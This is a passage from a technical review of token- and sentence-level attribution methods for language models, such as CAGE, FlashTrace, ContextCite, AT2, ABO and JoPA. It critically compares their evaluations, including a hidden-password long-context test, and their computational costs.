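2. Set negative scores to zero, and divide the rest by their total, so that the arrows into each generated sentence sum to 1.
3. For the sentence to be explained, multiply the weights along every path that leads back to a prompt sentence, and add up the paths.

Suppose the ferry model first copies the Sunday departure from the timetable and then writes a second sentence that gives the hour. Erasure might yield these scores:

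| Sentence explained | Timetable | Question | First answer sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, raw score | 3 | 1 | |
| First, as shares | 0.75 | 0.25 | |
| Second, raw score | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Second, as shares | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

If one looks only at direct scores, the timetable contributed nothing to the second sentence. CAGE gives the timetable $0.8 \times 0.75 = 0.6$ and the question $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.25 = 0.4$. With all the weights in a matrix $A$, the same calculation for every sentence at once is

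$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. $A$ holds the direct links, $A^2$ the paths with two links, and so on. The sum ends after finitely many terms because no path can return to an earlier sentence.

Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with the usual practice, which adds up the direct prompt scores and discards the rest. They used two sets of prompts with 500 examples each. Facts asks the model to repeat three of nine statements, and MorehopQA needs several steps of reasoning over a passage. Their test deletes prompt sentences from the highest-ranked down and records the probability of the original output. The area under that curve, called RISE, is smaller for a better ranking. These are the results for Qwen 3 8B:

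| Local method | MorehopQA, direct | MorehopQA, CAGE | Facts, direct | Facts, CAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.395 | 0.361 | 0.210 | 0.202 |
| Attention times Integrated Gradients | 0.383 | 0.369 | 0.235 | 0.232 |
| Erasure, change in the whole word distribution | 0.249 | 0.236 | 0.185 | 0.184 |
| ReAGent | 0.307 | 0.233 | 0.209 | 0.160 |
| Erasure, change in log-probability | 0.305 | 0.230 | 0.207 | 0.159 |

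When the comparisons included Llama 3 8B and a second metric, CAGE won all 40, by 11% on average. It also won all 40 comparisons with smaller Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, again by 11% on average, and all 40 on a set of arithmetic word problems, by 16%.

CAGE's gains are consistent but very uneven. It improved ReAGent and ordinary erasure by roughly a quarter on Qwen 3 8B and made almost no difference to some other methods. On MorehopQA, replacing ordinary erasure with the version that compares entire word distributions achieves about three quarters of CAGE's gain without a graph.

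The 40% average gain in the abstract comes from a different measure, on which CAGE won 17 of 20 comparisons. Walker and Ewetz inserted the words "Unrelated sentence." at several places in the arithmetic problems and checked whether the original sentences got roughly equal credit. This measure assumes that the model relied about equally on every original sentence, so it is closer to a test of plausibility than of faithfulness.

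### Thousands of reasoning tokens

Scoring every generated token separately takes far too long when a model reasons for thousands of tokens. FlashTrace, the method that Pan and colleagues propose, treats a stretch of generated text as one target. It can do this because the vector that attention copies from an earlier token $j$ is the same for every later token $i$ that receives it, apart from the attention weight:

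$$\sum_{i} \alpha_{i,j}\, v_j = v_j \sum_{i} \alpha_{i,j}$$

The program first adds up the attention weights $\alpha_{i,j}$, then processes each vector $v_j$ once. It scores each contribution by how much the target's representation would shrink without that contribution. For a target of 5,000 tokens, the program took under 20 seconds, compared with over 38 minutes for the fastest alternative.

To get past the reasoning, FlashTrace works in hops. The first hop explains the final answer and divides the credit between prompt and reasoning. The second explains the reasoning, with each token weighted by the credit it has just received. If $w^{(k)}$ is the prompt's credit in hop $k$ and $\rho_k$ the reasoning's share, the final scores are

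$$w = w^{(0)} + \rho_0\, w^{(1)} + \rho_0 \rho_1\, w^{(2)} + \dots$$

Suppose the first hop assigns 15% to the prompt and 85% to the reasoning, and the second reassigns 40% of the reasoning's share to the prompt. The prompt then ends up with $0.15 + 0.85 \times 0.4 = 0.49$. The other 51% stays assigned to the reasoning unless someone runs more hops. Pan and colleagues used one extra hop because they found this was usually enough.

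The extra hop helps most when the model has to follow a chain. In tasks where one variable takes its value from another, FlashTrace ranked 51% to 76% of the key prompt tokens in the top tenth, and no other method got above 26%. When the model only had to look up facts in a long text, FlashTrace did about as well as the best older method or moderately better. An exhaustive version that traces every reasoning token separately had a slightly better RISE score on MorehopQA (0.116 against 0.128, where lower is better) but took 11.2 seconds instead of 0.72.

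*Tokengeist* (2026) applies the same idea to conversations in which a model works as an agent over many turns. It traces each intermediate turn back through that turn's own context. With this tracing, attention-based methods found 87% of the true source turns on TauBench, a set of such conversations, up from 18%.

In the same study, recursion also improved a scorer based on similarity of meaning, from 39.8% to 76.5%. That scorer doesn't use the model's internal computation, so it can't show what this particular model relied on. A high score therefore partly reflects finding the turns where a piece of information appears.

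### Counting every path

FlashTrace stops after a few hops, so it can miss influence that is spread thinly over many routes. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, add up all of them for vision-language models, which read images as well as text. Their method, VTRACE, scores each pair of tokens by how well what attention copies from the earlier one matches the overall update at the later one. It then sums the paths with a Katz series, a formula that Leo Katz devised in 1953 to rank people in a social network:

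$$R = \gamma W + \gamma^2 W^2 + \gamma^3 W^3 + \dots = (I - \gamma W)^{-1} - I$$

Here $W$ holds the pairwise scores, divided by the largest one. The sum resembles CAGE's, but the incoming weights needn't sum to 1, and the factor $\gamma$ sets how much a longer path counts. Because $\gamma$ is chosen rather than measured, the balance between direct and indirect influence depends partly on that choice.

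In one example, the model's answer depends on a police officer's cap in an image divided into 176 patches. Direct attribution ranks the cap 164th. Following only the strongest path raises it to 51st, and adding up all paths raises it to second.

*FlowTracer*, the method in *How Does Reasoning Flow?* (2026), also works on a graph of attention between tokens, but it requires the flow into each token to equal the flow out of it on the way to the answer. The paper states that it does not claim attention fully explains reasoning. It also says the method needs an answer at one place in the text, which makes it hard to apply to open-ended answers.

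### Paths through the layers

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, also follow paths, but these run through the network's layers to a single target token. The model's earlier words are simply part of the input. The score of token $i$ for the target at position $T$ is

$$s_i = M_i\,\big(\beta S_i + \gamma K_i\big)$$

$M_i$ is the share of attention flow from token $i$ that ends at the target. $S_i$ measures curvature, or how quickly the gradient changes near the token's embedding. $K_i$ is the change in the distribution over possible next tokens when a mask replaces token $i$. Pramanik and colleagues weight $S_i$ and $K_i$ equally.

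They include curvature because a gradient can be zero even when the token matters. Curvature can detect such a token at a peak of the function, but not on a plateau. In the earlier film review example, the capped score is flat around the input, so the gradient and curvature for "funny" are both zero, and only the masking term would detect the word's effect.

In the HETA paper's own tests, HETA beat the other methods by large margins. On one dataset with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, it scored 10.3 on a measure of how far the output shifts under perturbation, and the next best method scored 2.05. A second set of results is hard to interpret. That test uses paragraphs that join a story to a science passage, and the score is the attribution on the science part minus the attribution on the story. Since the two parts sum to 1, the score can't exceed 1, yet the reported values for HETA run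 from 4.25 to 5.10. The target in that test is also the first token of the answer, so there is no earlier generated text for influence to pass through.

Yuan and colleagues later ran HETA on a vision-language model with full reasoning, a use it wasn't built for. On tests combining images and text, it did about as well as attention rollout, although HETA had scored 10.3 on the GPT-J test and attention rollout only 0.41.

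### Does multiplying along a path give the total effect?

In the two-token example, multiplying the local scores gives the effect of "Sunday" on "seven" through "weekend". Deleting "Sunday" lowers the probability of "weekend" by 0.8, and replacing "weekend" with "weekday" lowers the probability of "seven" by 0.8, so the combined effect is $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$. This works because each local score is a change in probability and because the replacement is exactly what the model would have written instead.

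The second condition usually fails. Suppose the word "ferry" in the prompt makes the model write "ferry" 90% of the time and "boat" otherwise. Without it, the proportions are reversed. After either word, the model writes "leaves" with probability 0.9. If an attribution method replaces "ferry" in the answer with a gap, the probability of "leaves" drops to 0.1. The product along the path is again 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, but the total effect of the prompt's "ferry" on "leaves" is 0, because the model would otherwise have written "boat", and "leaves" is just as likely after "boat". Tracing paths through one fixed answer doesn't show what the model would have written instead.

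Tracing paths can also miss influence. If the departure time appears twice in the reasoning, deleting either copy alone may not change the final answer. Erasure then gives both copies a score of zero, so every path from the timetable through them disappears.

CAGE's normalisation creates another problem by converting effects into shares. Suppose two generated tokens matter equally to the final one. Deleting prompt word $u$ lowers the probability of the first by 0.01, deleting $v$ lowers the probability of the second by 0.8, and neither token depends on any other prompt word. Because each token's row must sum to 1, $u$ and $v$ each get half the credit, even though the total effect of $v$ is 80 times as large.

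Leaving out the normalisation isn't clearly an improvement. When Walker and Ewetz tried it with erasure on 100 MorehopQA examples, the RISE score worsened from 0.186 to 0.212, and in their illustrations the path sums exploded. They describe CAGE as an abstraction for tracing influence, not a direct account of what the network computes. Pan and colleagues likewise say that their scores measure how much information a token contributes rather than its causal effect, and they rely on deletion tests to connect the two.

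### Tests that keep the old answer

Those deletion tests don't measure total effects either. Walker and Ewetz, Pan and colleagues, and Yuan and colleagues all delete parts of the input and calculate how probable the original output still is. None of these tests lets the model write a new one. For a whole answer, the drop in log-probability splits into one term per token:

$$\log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y \mid x_{\neg i}) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \big[\log p(y_m \mid x, y_{<m}) - \log p(y_m \mid x_{\neg i}, y_{<m})\big]$$

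Every term compares the same token after the same prefix, so each one measures a direct effect. The sum omits any influence that works by changing the model's words. If the test scored only "seven" in the two-token example, removing "Sunday" would not change the score, and a method that correctly credited "Sunday" with influencing the hour would look unfaithful.

Tracing paths still improves the results. When Yuan and colleagues removed the path sum from VTRACE, its score on an insertion test, where higher is better, fell from 0.610 to 0.470. The likely reason is that a prompt can affect later words not only by changing the earlier answer words but also by changing the model's internal states at their positions. The model recomputes these states when the prompt changes, even if the answer words stay the same, and uses them through attention to produce later words. A path sum includes this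 indirect influence, while a pairwise attention score misses it. The improvement is therefore real, but it concerns information passed along inside the network while the words stay the same.

That explanation doesn't apply to CAGE with erasure, since erasing a prompt sentence already alters all the later internal states. The gain in that case may come from a mismatch between the text explained and the text tested. On the arithmetic problems, the direct method explains only the final sentence. If the original output in the test includes the intermediate sentences, CAGE has an advantage because it also accounts for those sentences. A fairer baseline would add up direct scores over every sentence whose probability the test measures.

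### Letting the model write again

The simplest way to measure a total effect is to change the text, let the model continue many times, and count the outcomes. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, did this for sentences of a model's reasoning. They used a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, DeepSeek R1-Distill Qwen-14B, and ten mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem they took one correct and one incorrect solution. To score a sentence:

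1. Cut the reasoning just before the sentence and let the model continue to a final answer, 100 times.
2. Cut it just after the sentence and do the same.
3. From the first group, keep only the continuations whose next sentence differs in meaning from the original.
4. Compare the final answers of the two groups with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart.

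In one problem, the model was asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasoned that five digits at four bits each make 20, which is wrong because the leading 6 needs only three bits. Its chance of reaching the right answer, 19, fell steadily over several sentences. In the thirteenth sentence, the model proposed converting the number to decimal first, and the chance rose sharply.

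An older technique interrupts the model after each sentence and forces it to answer immediately. This misses the thirteenth sentence, because the model can't give the right answer until it has done the conversion. Over all 20 solutions, the older technique gave the highest scores to calculations, while resampling gave higher scores to sentences where the model makes a plan or goes back on an earlier step. Both results are plausible, since a calculation may be necessary for the answer but already inevitable once the model has settled on a plan.

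The same procedure works for a prompt word if we delete the word and collect new answers. The text-only scalarizers in MExGen do nearly this, because they compare the original answer with a newly generated one.

Resampling takes a lot of compute, however. The solutions averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens. The continuations that keep one sentence can be reused as those that drop the next, but at 100 per sentence, an average solution still needs about 14,400. If the average continuation is half as long as the solution, explaining one solution takes roughly 30 million tokens.

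Even then the results are noisy. With 100 continuations, the measured frequency of an answer that appears about half the time has a standard error of 0.05, and the difference between two such groups has a standard error of about 0.07. That is precise enough to detect an effect of 0.64 but not one of 0.05. Reducing the standard error of the difference to 0.005 takes 20,000 continuations per group. Most words in a long prompt probably have small effects, so resampling is much better suited to testing a few suspected words than to scoring every word for a heatmap.

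The third step, the filter, makes the score noisier for some sentences and changes what it measures. If the model writes much the same sentence in 90 of 100 continuations, only ten remain for the comparison. The filtered score then describes what would happen if the model said something different, which it rarely does. Without the filter, the comparison gives the total effect of removing the sentence, which in this case would be small. The filtered score is useful for finding out what a sentence does, but a high value doesn't mean that deleting the sentence would change the answer much.

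A deleted idea can also come back later in the continuation. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that they don't formally examine error correction and that several independent causes may lead to the same later sentence. The follow-up *Thought Branches* (2025) resamples repeatedly to measure how resilient a sentence is.

Bogdan and colleagues also measured direct effects in the same solutions by blocking all attention to one sentence, keeping the later text unchanged, and recording how much the model's predictions for each later sentence changed. The rank correlation between these direct effects and the effects from resampling averaged 0.20, and 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. It was positive in 19 of the 20 solutions, and they consider it substantial given the noise in resampling. It is still a weak basis for inferring total effects from direct ones. Part of the disagreement may come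 from the blocking, which they note puts the model in conditions that never occur in normal use.

With these measurements, researchers could also multiply the direct effects along paths, as CAGE does, and check whether the result matches the resampled effects better than 0.20. None of the path-tracing studies ran this test. A better match would be much stronger evidence for path methods than another improvement in predicting the probability of an old answer.

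## Do attribution scores hold up with long prompts and large models?

Most of the classifier tests used texts of a few sentences or paragraphs. People often give chat models whole documents, so an attribution method has to find a few relevant tokens among thousands. Longer texts also take more computation, and the design of some large models breaks an assumption behind Integrated Gradients.

### A password hidden in a long text

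In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested attribution methods by hiding an invented fact in a long, irrelevant text. Each prompt contains a system prompt (standing instructions to the model), a distractor passage with a secret message somewhere inside it, and a final question about the message. In their example, the message is "The password to get into the zone of Hagazin is 'Yin'". Because "Hagazin" is invented, the model can't know the password from training. They checked that the model answered correctly, then used the attribution methods to score how much each prompt token contributed to the output token "Yin".

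Their measure is the hit ratio, the share of the total attribution that falls on the parts of the prompt they consider relevant:

$$\text{hit ratio} = \frac{\text{scores of the system prompt, secret message and question}}{\text{scores of all tokens}}$$

Zhang and colleagues tested seven existing methods on Llama-2-7B: the gradient norm, gradient times input, attention rollout, TokenSHAP, AtMan, TDD and AT2. AtMan changes how much attention the model pays to a token, TDD projects the model's internal states onto its vocabulary, and AT2 learns how much to rely on each attention head. Hit ratios fell steeply once the prompt was longer than about 1,000 tokens. Beyond 2,000 tokens, several methods did little better than giving every token the same score.

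The equal-scores baseline makes it possible to separate two reasons for the fall. Its hit ratio was 7.5% at 1,000 tokens and 1.88% at 4,000, so about 75 tokens counted as relevant at both lengths. If $h$ is a method's hit ratio and $n$ is the baseline's, the average relevant token scores

$$\frac{h/(1-h)}{n/(1-n)}$$

times as much as the average distractor token. The last two columns of the table give this number. ABO is Zhang and colleagues' own method.

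| Method | Hit ratio, 1,000 tokens | Hit ratio, 4,000 tokens | Relevant ÷ distractor, 1,000 | Relevant ÷ distractor, 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scores | 7.5% | 1.9% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gradient norm | 11.5% | 2.3% | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Gradient times input | 12.2% | 1.7% | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| TDD | 15.6% | 3.4% | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| TokenSHAP | 17.7% | 5.2% | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| AtMan | 19.9% | 4.3% | 3.1 | 2.4 |
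| AT2 | 21.2% | 6.6% | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| ABO | 41.8% | 18.8% | 8.8 | 12.1 |

AT2's hit ratio fell by more than two thirds, but a relevant token still scored more than three times as much as a distractor. AT2 was no worse at distinguishing the two in the longer prompt, and its hit ratio fell because there were four times as many distractors, each with a small score. The same is true of TokenSHAP. The two gradient methods got worse at distinguishing them, and at 4,000 tokens gradient times input scored the average distractor slightly higher than the average relevant token.

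### What the hit ratio measures

A method can rank every relevant token above every distractor and still have a low hit ratio. Suppose 20 relevant tokens each score 1 and 4,000 distractors each score 0.01. The distractors' scores add up to 40, so the hit ratio is $20/(20+40)$, or 33%. If one relevant token instead scores 40 and the other 19 score 0, the hit ratio rises to 50%, even though those 19 now rank below every distractor.

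The ratio is also hard to interpret for methods that can produce negative scores, such as gradient times input. If the relevant tokens' scores sum to 3 and the distractors' to −2, the total is 1 and the ratio is 300%, unless one first takes absolute values or sets negative scores to zero.

In their answer key, Zhang and colleagues assume that the distractors have no causal influence on the answer, but they don't delete any to check. Thousands of distractors could each have a tiny real effect on the probability of "Yin". They also count the whole system prompt as relevant, including an instruction to keep answers short, which may have had little to do with the password.

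Still, the errors are uneven. In a heatmap of AT2's scores, punctuation and common words such as "the" get a lot of credit, much as template tokens took a large share in Nguyen's measurements. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the methods give high scores to tokens that attract attention, as if those tokens caused the answer.

They also ran a test that uses only the order of the scores. They deleted the lowest-scoring tokens from long question-answering prompts and recorded how often the model still answered correctly. These are the percentages for Qwen3-14B:

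| Share of tokens deleted | Equal scores | Gradient norm | AT2 | ABO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45.5 | 79.6 | 81.2 | 81.7 |
| 90% | 3.6 | 41.0 | 56.0 | 65.1 |
| 95% | 0.0 | 10.1 | 36.2 | 51.2 |

The gradient norm had almost the same hit ratio as equal scores at 4,000 tokens, yet here it does far better than them. The results come from different models and tasks, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but they suggest that a low hit ratio is poor evidence that a ranking is useless. Most of these methods would help someone find the important tenth of a document, but none would give scores that can be read as percentages of responsibility, since even ABO gave over 80% of the credit to distractors at 4,000 tokens.

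The hidden-message test covers long prompts but not long outputs, because the target is one short answer. In a version with answers of several tokens, AT2's hit ratio was lower, at 15.4% for 1,000-token prompts and 4.4% for 4,000-token prompts. The test includes nothing like a 500-token answer in which each sentence draws on a different part of the prompt.

These results also provide little evidence about the effect of model size. With 10,000-token prompts, AT2's hit ratio was 5.6% on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and 5.0% on a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. The difference is small, but the second model is only twice as large and comes from a different developer.

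### Attention bias optimisation

ABO stands for attention bias optimisation. Before a transformer computes its attention weights, it calculates a raw score $L_{i,j}$ for how much position $i$ should attend to token $j$. ABO adds an adjustable bias $\alpha_j$ to every raw score that points to token $j$, in all layers and heads:

$$L_{i,j} \leftarrow L_{i,j} + \alpha_j$$

It then searches for the biases that minimise

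$$-\log p(\text{target} \mid x, \alpha) + \lambda \sum_j \sigma(\alpha_j)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes each bias into the range from 0 to 1. The first term rewards biases that make the target more likely. The second is a penalty that grows with every token's bias, so only tokens that help the target should keep a large one. The search takes 50 to 200 steps, and the biases it finds are the attribution scores.

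The idea came from prompts with three contradictory passwords, "Yin", "Vin" and "Kin". The model usually chose the first. When Zhang and colleagues gradually increased attention to the second message, the probability of "Vin" rose from about 14% to about 40%, and the model's answer changed.

ABO leads in the hidden-message test partly because its penalty lowers the scores of tokens that don't help, which directly raises the hit ratio. The deletion test is therefore better evidence for ABO. In that test, ABO leads AT2 by 9 points with 90% of the tokens deleted and by 15 points with 95% deleted, but by almost nothing with half deleted.

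A second concern is that ABO measures what would happen if the model paid more attention to a token, not how much the model relied on it. If a prompt stated the password twice and the model used only the first copy, more attention to the second copy could also make "Yin" more likely. Zhang and colleagues showed how large this kind of effect can be, using 50 arithmetic problems that a model had answered wrongly after overlooking a word, such as "remaining" in "25% of the remaining". When they manually increased attention to the overlooked words, the model solved 45 of the problems. This is useful for repairing errors, but those words had so much potential influence because the model had neglected them.

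Zhang and colleagues also report that ABO's results vary between runs, and that running a separate search for every example makes it expensive.

### Deleting sentences at random

An alternative is to score sentences instead of tokens and assume that only a few of them matter. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, do this for documents that a user supplies along with a question. Their method is a linear surrogate like LIME, with four steps:

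1. Delete each sentence of the document with probability one half, and compute the probability $p$ that the model gives to its original answer, or to one statement in it.
2. Repeat this for a few dozen random selections $v$, each a list of ones and zeros for sentences kept and deleted.
3. Convert each probability to $g = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which has no upper or lower limit and therefore suits a linear model better.
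4. Fit weights $w$ and a constant $b$ that minimise the expression below, and use the weights as attribution scores.

$$\sum_v \big(g(v) - b - w \cdot v\big)^2 + \lambda \sum_i |w_i|$$

The second term, known as the LASSO penalty, sets most of the weights to zero, so the method needs few measurements. In one example, Llama-3-8B answers a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences, and measurements from 32 random selections of sentences are enough. Without the penalty, infinitely many sets of 98 weights would fit those 32 measurements perfectly.

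The shortcut works only if few sentences matter. Cohen-Wang and colleagues checked this on news summaries and factual questions, counting a sentence as relevant if removing it at least halved or doubled the probability of the statement. Usually only a handful were relevant, even in long documents. The assumption seems much less safe for an answer about a report's overall tone, because that answer might depend slightly on every sentence.

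Random selections also help with repeated information, which erasure misses. Suppose two sentences both say when the last ferry leaves. The converted probability $g$ is 4 (a probability of 98%) if either sentence is present and −4 (2%) if both are gone. Deleting either sentence alone changes nothing, so erasure gives both a score of 0. In the random selections, the other sentence is missing half of the time, and then including this one raises $g$ by 8. The average effect is 4, so both sentences get a weight of about 4. The linear model still only approximates $g$. With those weights and the best constant, −2, it predicts 6 when both sentences are present, 2 when one is and −2 when neither is, so every prediction is off by 2.

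Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluated ContextCite by deleting the top-scoring sentences and measuring the drop in the original answer's log-probability. They also measured how well the summed scores of the remaining sentences predicted the effect of new random deletions, using a rank correlation called the linear datamodeling score. They tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini on up to 1,000 examples each of news summaries, questions about a Wikipedia article and questions that combine several documents. They conclude that the method effectively identifies the sentences responsible for an answer. The linear datamodeling score suits ContextCite especially well because the method learns from random deletions.

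ContextCite removes whole sentences, so the remaining sentences are still grammatical. Out-of-distribution inputs should therefore be less of a problem for it than for the word-deletion tests on Gemma, although removing a sentence can leave a pronoun without the name it refers to.

### Learning which attention heads to trust

ContextCite has to repeat its deletions for every answer. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) introduces AT2 (Attribution with Attention), which is designed to do the deletions once and reuse the result. AT2 relies on differences in what attention heads do. In one example, Phi-3.5-mini is given a report of an American football match and outputs the distances of a player's three field goals. One head in layer 19 attends strongly to "27", "21" and "25" in the report, while some other heads attend to apparently unrelated words.

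AT2 gives each head $h$ in each layer $l$ a coefficient $\theta_{l,h}$ and computes the score of source $i$, which can be a token or a sentence, as

$$s_i = \sum_{l,h} \theta_{l,h}\, a_i^{(l,h)}$$

Here $a_i^{(l,h)}$ is the head's attention to the source, averaged over the answer tokens. If all the coefficients are equal, this reduces to the simple attention average from the start of the report. To learn better coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues took 2,000 training examples, made 32 random deletions in each, and adjusted the coefficients to maximize the correlation between the summed scores and the measured effects. That takes about 64,000 forward passes for each language model.

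Once AT2 is trained, it explains a new answer in less than half the time of one forward pass. ContextCite needs at least 32 forward passes per answer, so AT2 takes less total time, including training, after roughly 2,000 explanations.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues used the same two measures as for ContextCite and explained answers one sentence at a time. They tested Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini on 400 examples from each of four sets of documents and questions. AT2 beat the gradient norm and average attention on every model. It did about as well as a ContextCite-style surrogate that used many more deletions, even on Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention did badly. Coefficients learned from general instructions worked nearly as well as those learned from the task itself. AT2 also worked on a reasoning model, tracing its final answers back to its written reasoning.

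### Why AT2 does well in one test and badly in another

In its own evaluation, AT2 performs nearly as well as methods that measure every answer separately. In the hidden-message test, however, it assigns 93% of its attribution to distractors at 4,000 tokens. Much of this difference is probably because the two evaluations use different metrics.

Take the earlier case again, with scores of 1 for 20 relevant tokens and 0.01 for 4,000 distractors. Suppose that the relevant tokens have equal, additive effects and the distractors have none. If each token is deleted with probability one half, a token with score $s$ adds $s^2/4$ to the variance of the predicted effects. The relevant tokens add $20/4 = 5$, and the distractors add $4{,}000 \times 0.01^2/4 = 0.1$. The correlation between predicted and actual effects is then

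$$\sqrt{5/5.1} \approx 0.99$$

The same scores therefore have a nearly perfect correlation and a hit ratio of 33%. Thousands of tiny errors in random directions barely affect the correlation, but the hit ratio adds up their full size. AT2's training rewards correlation, so removing these errors would barely improve its training objective. The errors are also hard to avoid because AT2 builds its scores from attention weights, and the softmax gives at least a little attention to every token a head can see.

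AT2's own tests assign credit only to the supplied document or the model's reasoning, while the hidden-message test assigns it across the whole prompt, including the high-attention tokens at the start. The hidden-message test also targets a single word rather than a sentence, and it uses the older Llama-2-7B instead of Llama-3.1-8B.

Prompt length alone is a less convincing explanation. Cohen-Wang and colleagues included Wikipedia articles of up to 20,000 characters (about 5,000 tokens at four characters per token). But they averaged their results over texts of different lengths, which could hide a decline on the longest ones.

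Some of AT2's weakness in the hidden-message test may come from how it ranks tokens, because ABO also kept more useful tokens than AT2 in the deletion test, where only the ranking mattered. Counting how many of the 75 relevant tokens are in AT2's top 75 would show how much of the problem lies in the ranking and how much in the background scores.

### Words that matter together

In *XPrompt*, Chang, Cao and colleagues (2024) look for a group of words whose joint removal changes the answer most. They renamed the method JoPA, for joint prompt attribution, in the published version, *JoPA* (2025). Their example is a request for a story about "the doctor and his patient". Deleting "doctor" alone has little effect because "patient" still implies a doctor, and vice versa. Erasing one word at a time therefore gives both words low scores and ranks "his" first.

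The user chooses the number of words, $k$. JoPA computes one gradient and starts with the $k$ tokens where it is largest. It then repeatedly swaps a token in the group for one outside it, favouring tokens with large gradients, and keeps the swap if the original answer becomes less likely. The result is a group of words with no score for how much each one contributed.

Chang and colleagues tested JoPA on two 7-billion-parameter chat models by masking the three chosen tokens. They measured how much of the original answer's probability was left, and how similar in meaning a newly written answer was to the original. These are the results for prompts from a news dataset, where lower is better in every column:

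| Tokens chosen by | Llama-2, probability left | Llama-2, similarity | Vicuna, probability left | Vicuna, similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.944 | 0.923 | 0.891 | 0.921 |
| Erasure (Captum) | 0.910 | 0.900 | 0.376 | 0.775 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.817 | 0.866 | 0.821 | 0.874 |
| JoPA | 0.604 | 0.841 | 0.317 | 0.772 |

JoPA had the lowest probability on both models, but its search minimises that probability, so the similarity of the new answers is a more independent check. By that measure, JoPA was only slightly ahead of Integrated Gradients on Llama-2 and practically level with erasure on Vicuna. Of the two older methods, Integrated Gradients did better than erasure on Llama-2 but clearly worse on Vicuna, so the better method can differ even between two chat models of the same size on the same kind of prompt. On the study's other two datasets, erasure scored better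 than Integrated Gradients on both models.

JoPA isn't really a test of long prompts, because Chang and colleagues required only 15 words. They used about 110 prompts from each dataset.

They also report that JoPA took about 15 seconds per prompt, against 1,170 to 1,807 seconds for Captum. They attribute Captum's slowness to adding the answer's tokens one at a time. Erasure doesn't require this, because a model can compute the probability of every token in a finished answer in a single forward pass. A 50-token prompt therefore needs only 51 passes, so most of the gap is probably due to Captum's implementation rather than to erasure.

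### How much computation an explanation takes

A forward pass runs the model on a text once, and a backward pass computes the gradient of one number. The table compares a 20-token review that gets one label with a 2,000-token prompt that gets a 500-token answer. Attribution can treat the long answer as one target or produce a separate heatmap over the prompt for each answer token.

| Method | Review, one label | Long answer as one target | A heatmap for each answer token |
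|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm or gradient times input | 1 forward, 1 backward | 1 forward, 1 backward | 1 forward, 500 backward |
| Integrated Gradients, 100 steps | 100 forward, 100 backward | 100 forward, 100 backward | 100 forward, 50,000 backward |
| Erasure, one prompt token at a time | 21 forward | 2,001 forward | 2,001 forward |
| ContextCite, 32 selections | 32 forward | 32 forward | 32 forward |
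| ABO, 50 to 200 steps | 50–200 of each | 50–200 of each | 25,000–100,000 of each |
| Exact Shapley values | About 1 million forward | About $10^{602}$ forward | About $10^{602}$ forward |

The difference in compute between the methods depends on the target. Attributing the answer as a whole takes two passes with gradients and 2,001 with erasure. To produce a separate heatmap for each answer token, gradient methods need a new backward pass per token. Erasure produces all 500 heatmaps from the same 2,001 passes, because each forward pass already gives the probability of every answer token. Erasure would need another 499 passes to include the model's own earlier words in the attribution.

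These counts understate the difference between the two settings because each pass over the long text also takes more computation. Erasure processes about 420 tokens for the review and 5 million for the long prompt, roughly 12,000 times as many. If the review goes to a 124-million-parameter classifier and the long prompt to an 8-billion-parameter chat model, and computation per token grows in proportion to model size, the second explanation takes about 770,000 times as much computation. Reusing the work done before each deleted token would save about 40% of that.

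Scoring 100 sentences instead of 2,000 tokens cuts erasure from 2,001 passes to 101, which is why sentence-level methods are popular. But a sentence-level heatmap can't show that the model misread one word.

### Models that switch between experts

Many large models, like OLMoE, use a mixture-of-experts design, in which a router picks a few sub-networks, or experts, for each token. A small change in the input can make the router pick a different expert, and the output then changes abruptly.

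Integrated Gradients can't account for such jumps. Suppose $f(x) = x$ below 0.5, where the router picks one expert, and $f(x) = x + 1$ from 0.5 upwards, where it picks another. The output rises by 2 between a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. But the gradient is 1 on both sides of the jump, so Integrated Gradients gives the feature a score of 1 and misses half the change, even with more steps.

Nguyen measured the completeness error on 60 questions using OLMoE. This error is the gap between the sum of the scores and the actual change in output, as a share of that change. Nguyen computed it first with the router selecting experts again at every step along the path, then with its selections fixed to those for the real input. The table gives the median errors.

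| Steps | Router free to switch | Router frozen |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 121% | 37% |
| 200 | 47% | 17% |

At 200 steps, freezing the router reduced the error on 57 of the 60 questions. With the router free, the error didn't fall steadily as the steps increased, as it had been 56% at 20 steps. Small trials on two other mixture-of-experts models, Qwen1.5-MoE and Mixtral, showed the same general pattern. On a linear model, where Integrated Gradients should be exact, Nguyen's code gave almost no error, so a programming mistake is unlikely to explain the results.

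However, freezing the router changes the function being explained. In the example above, the frozen function is $x + 1$ along the whole path, so the output rises by 1 and Integrated Gradients accounts for all of it. But the real model would have used the other expert at the baseline, so the scores no longer explain its change in output from baseline to input.

Routing doesn't account for all of the error either, since the error was still 17% with the router frozen. On the instruction-tuned version of Steerling-8B, the diffusion model, the error was 21% at 256 steps and 13% at 2,048. The 20 to 300 steps that Sundararajan and colleagues found sufficient for most networks weren't enough for these language models. Anyone who uses Integrated Gradients on a new model should measure the completeness error before trusting the sums.

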